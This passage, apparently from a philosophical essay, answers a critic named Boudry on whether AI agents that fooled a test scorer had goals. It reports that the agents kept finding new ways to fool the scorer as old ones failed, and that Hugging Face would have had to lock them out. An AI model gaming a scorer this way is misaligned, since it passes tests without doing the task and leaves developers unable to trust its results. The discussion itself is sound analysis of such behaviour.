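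Boudry could reply that fooling the scorer was only a means to passing the test, the target the developers had set. That may well be true, but fooling the scorer would still be a goal in the sense that matters for prediction, because the agents kept finding new ways to do it when the old ones failed. Whether they also had something at stake, as an animal does, is a separate question, and Hugging Face would have had to lock them out either way.
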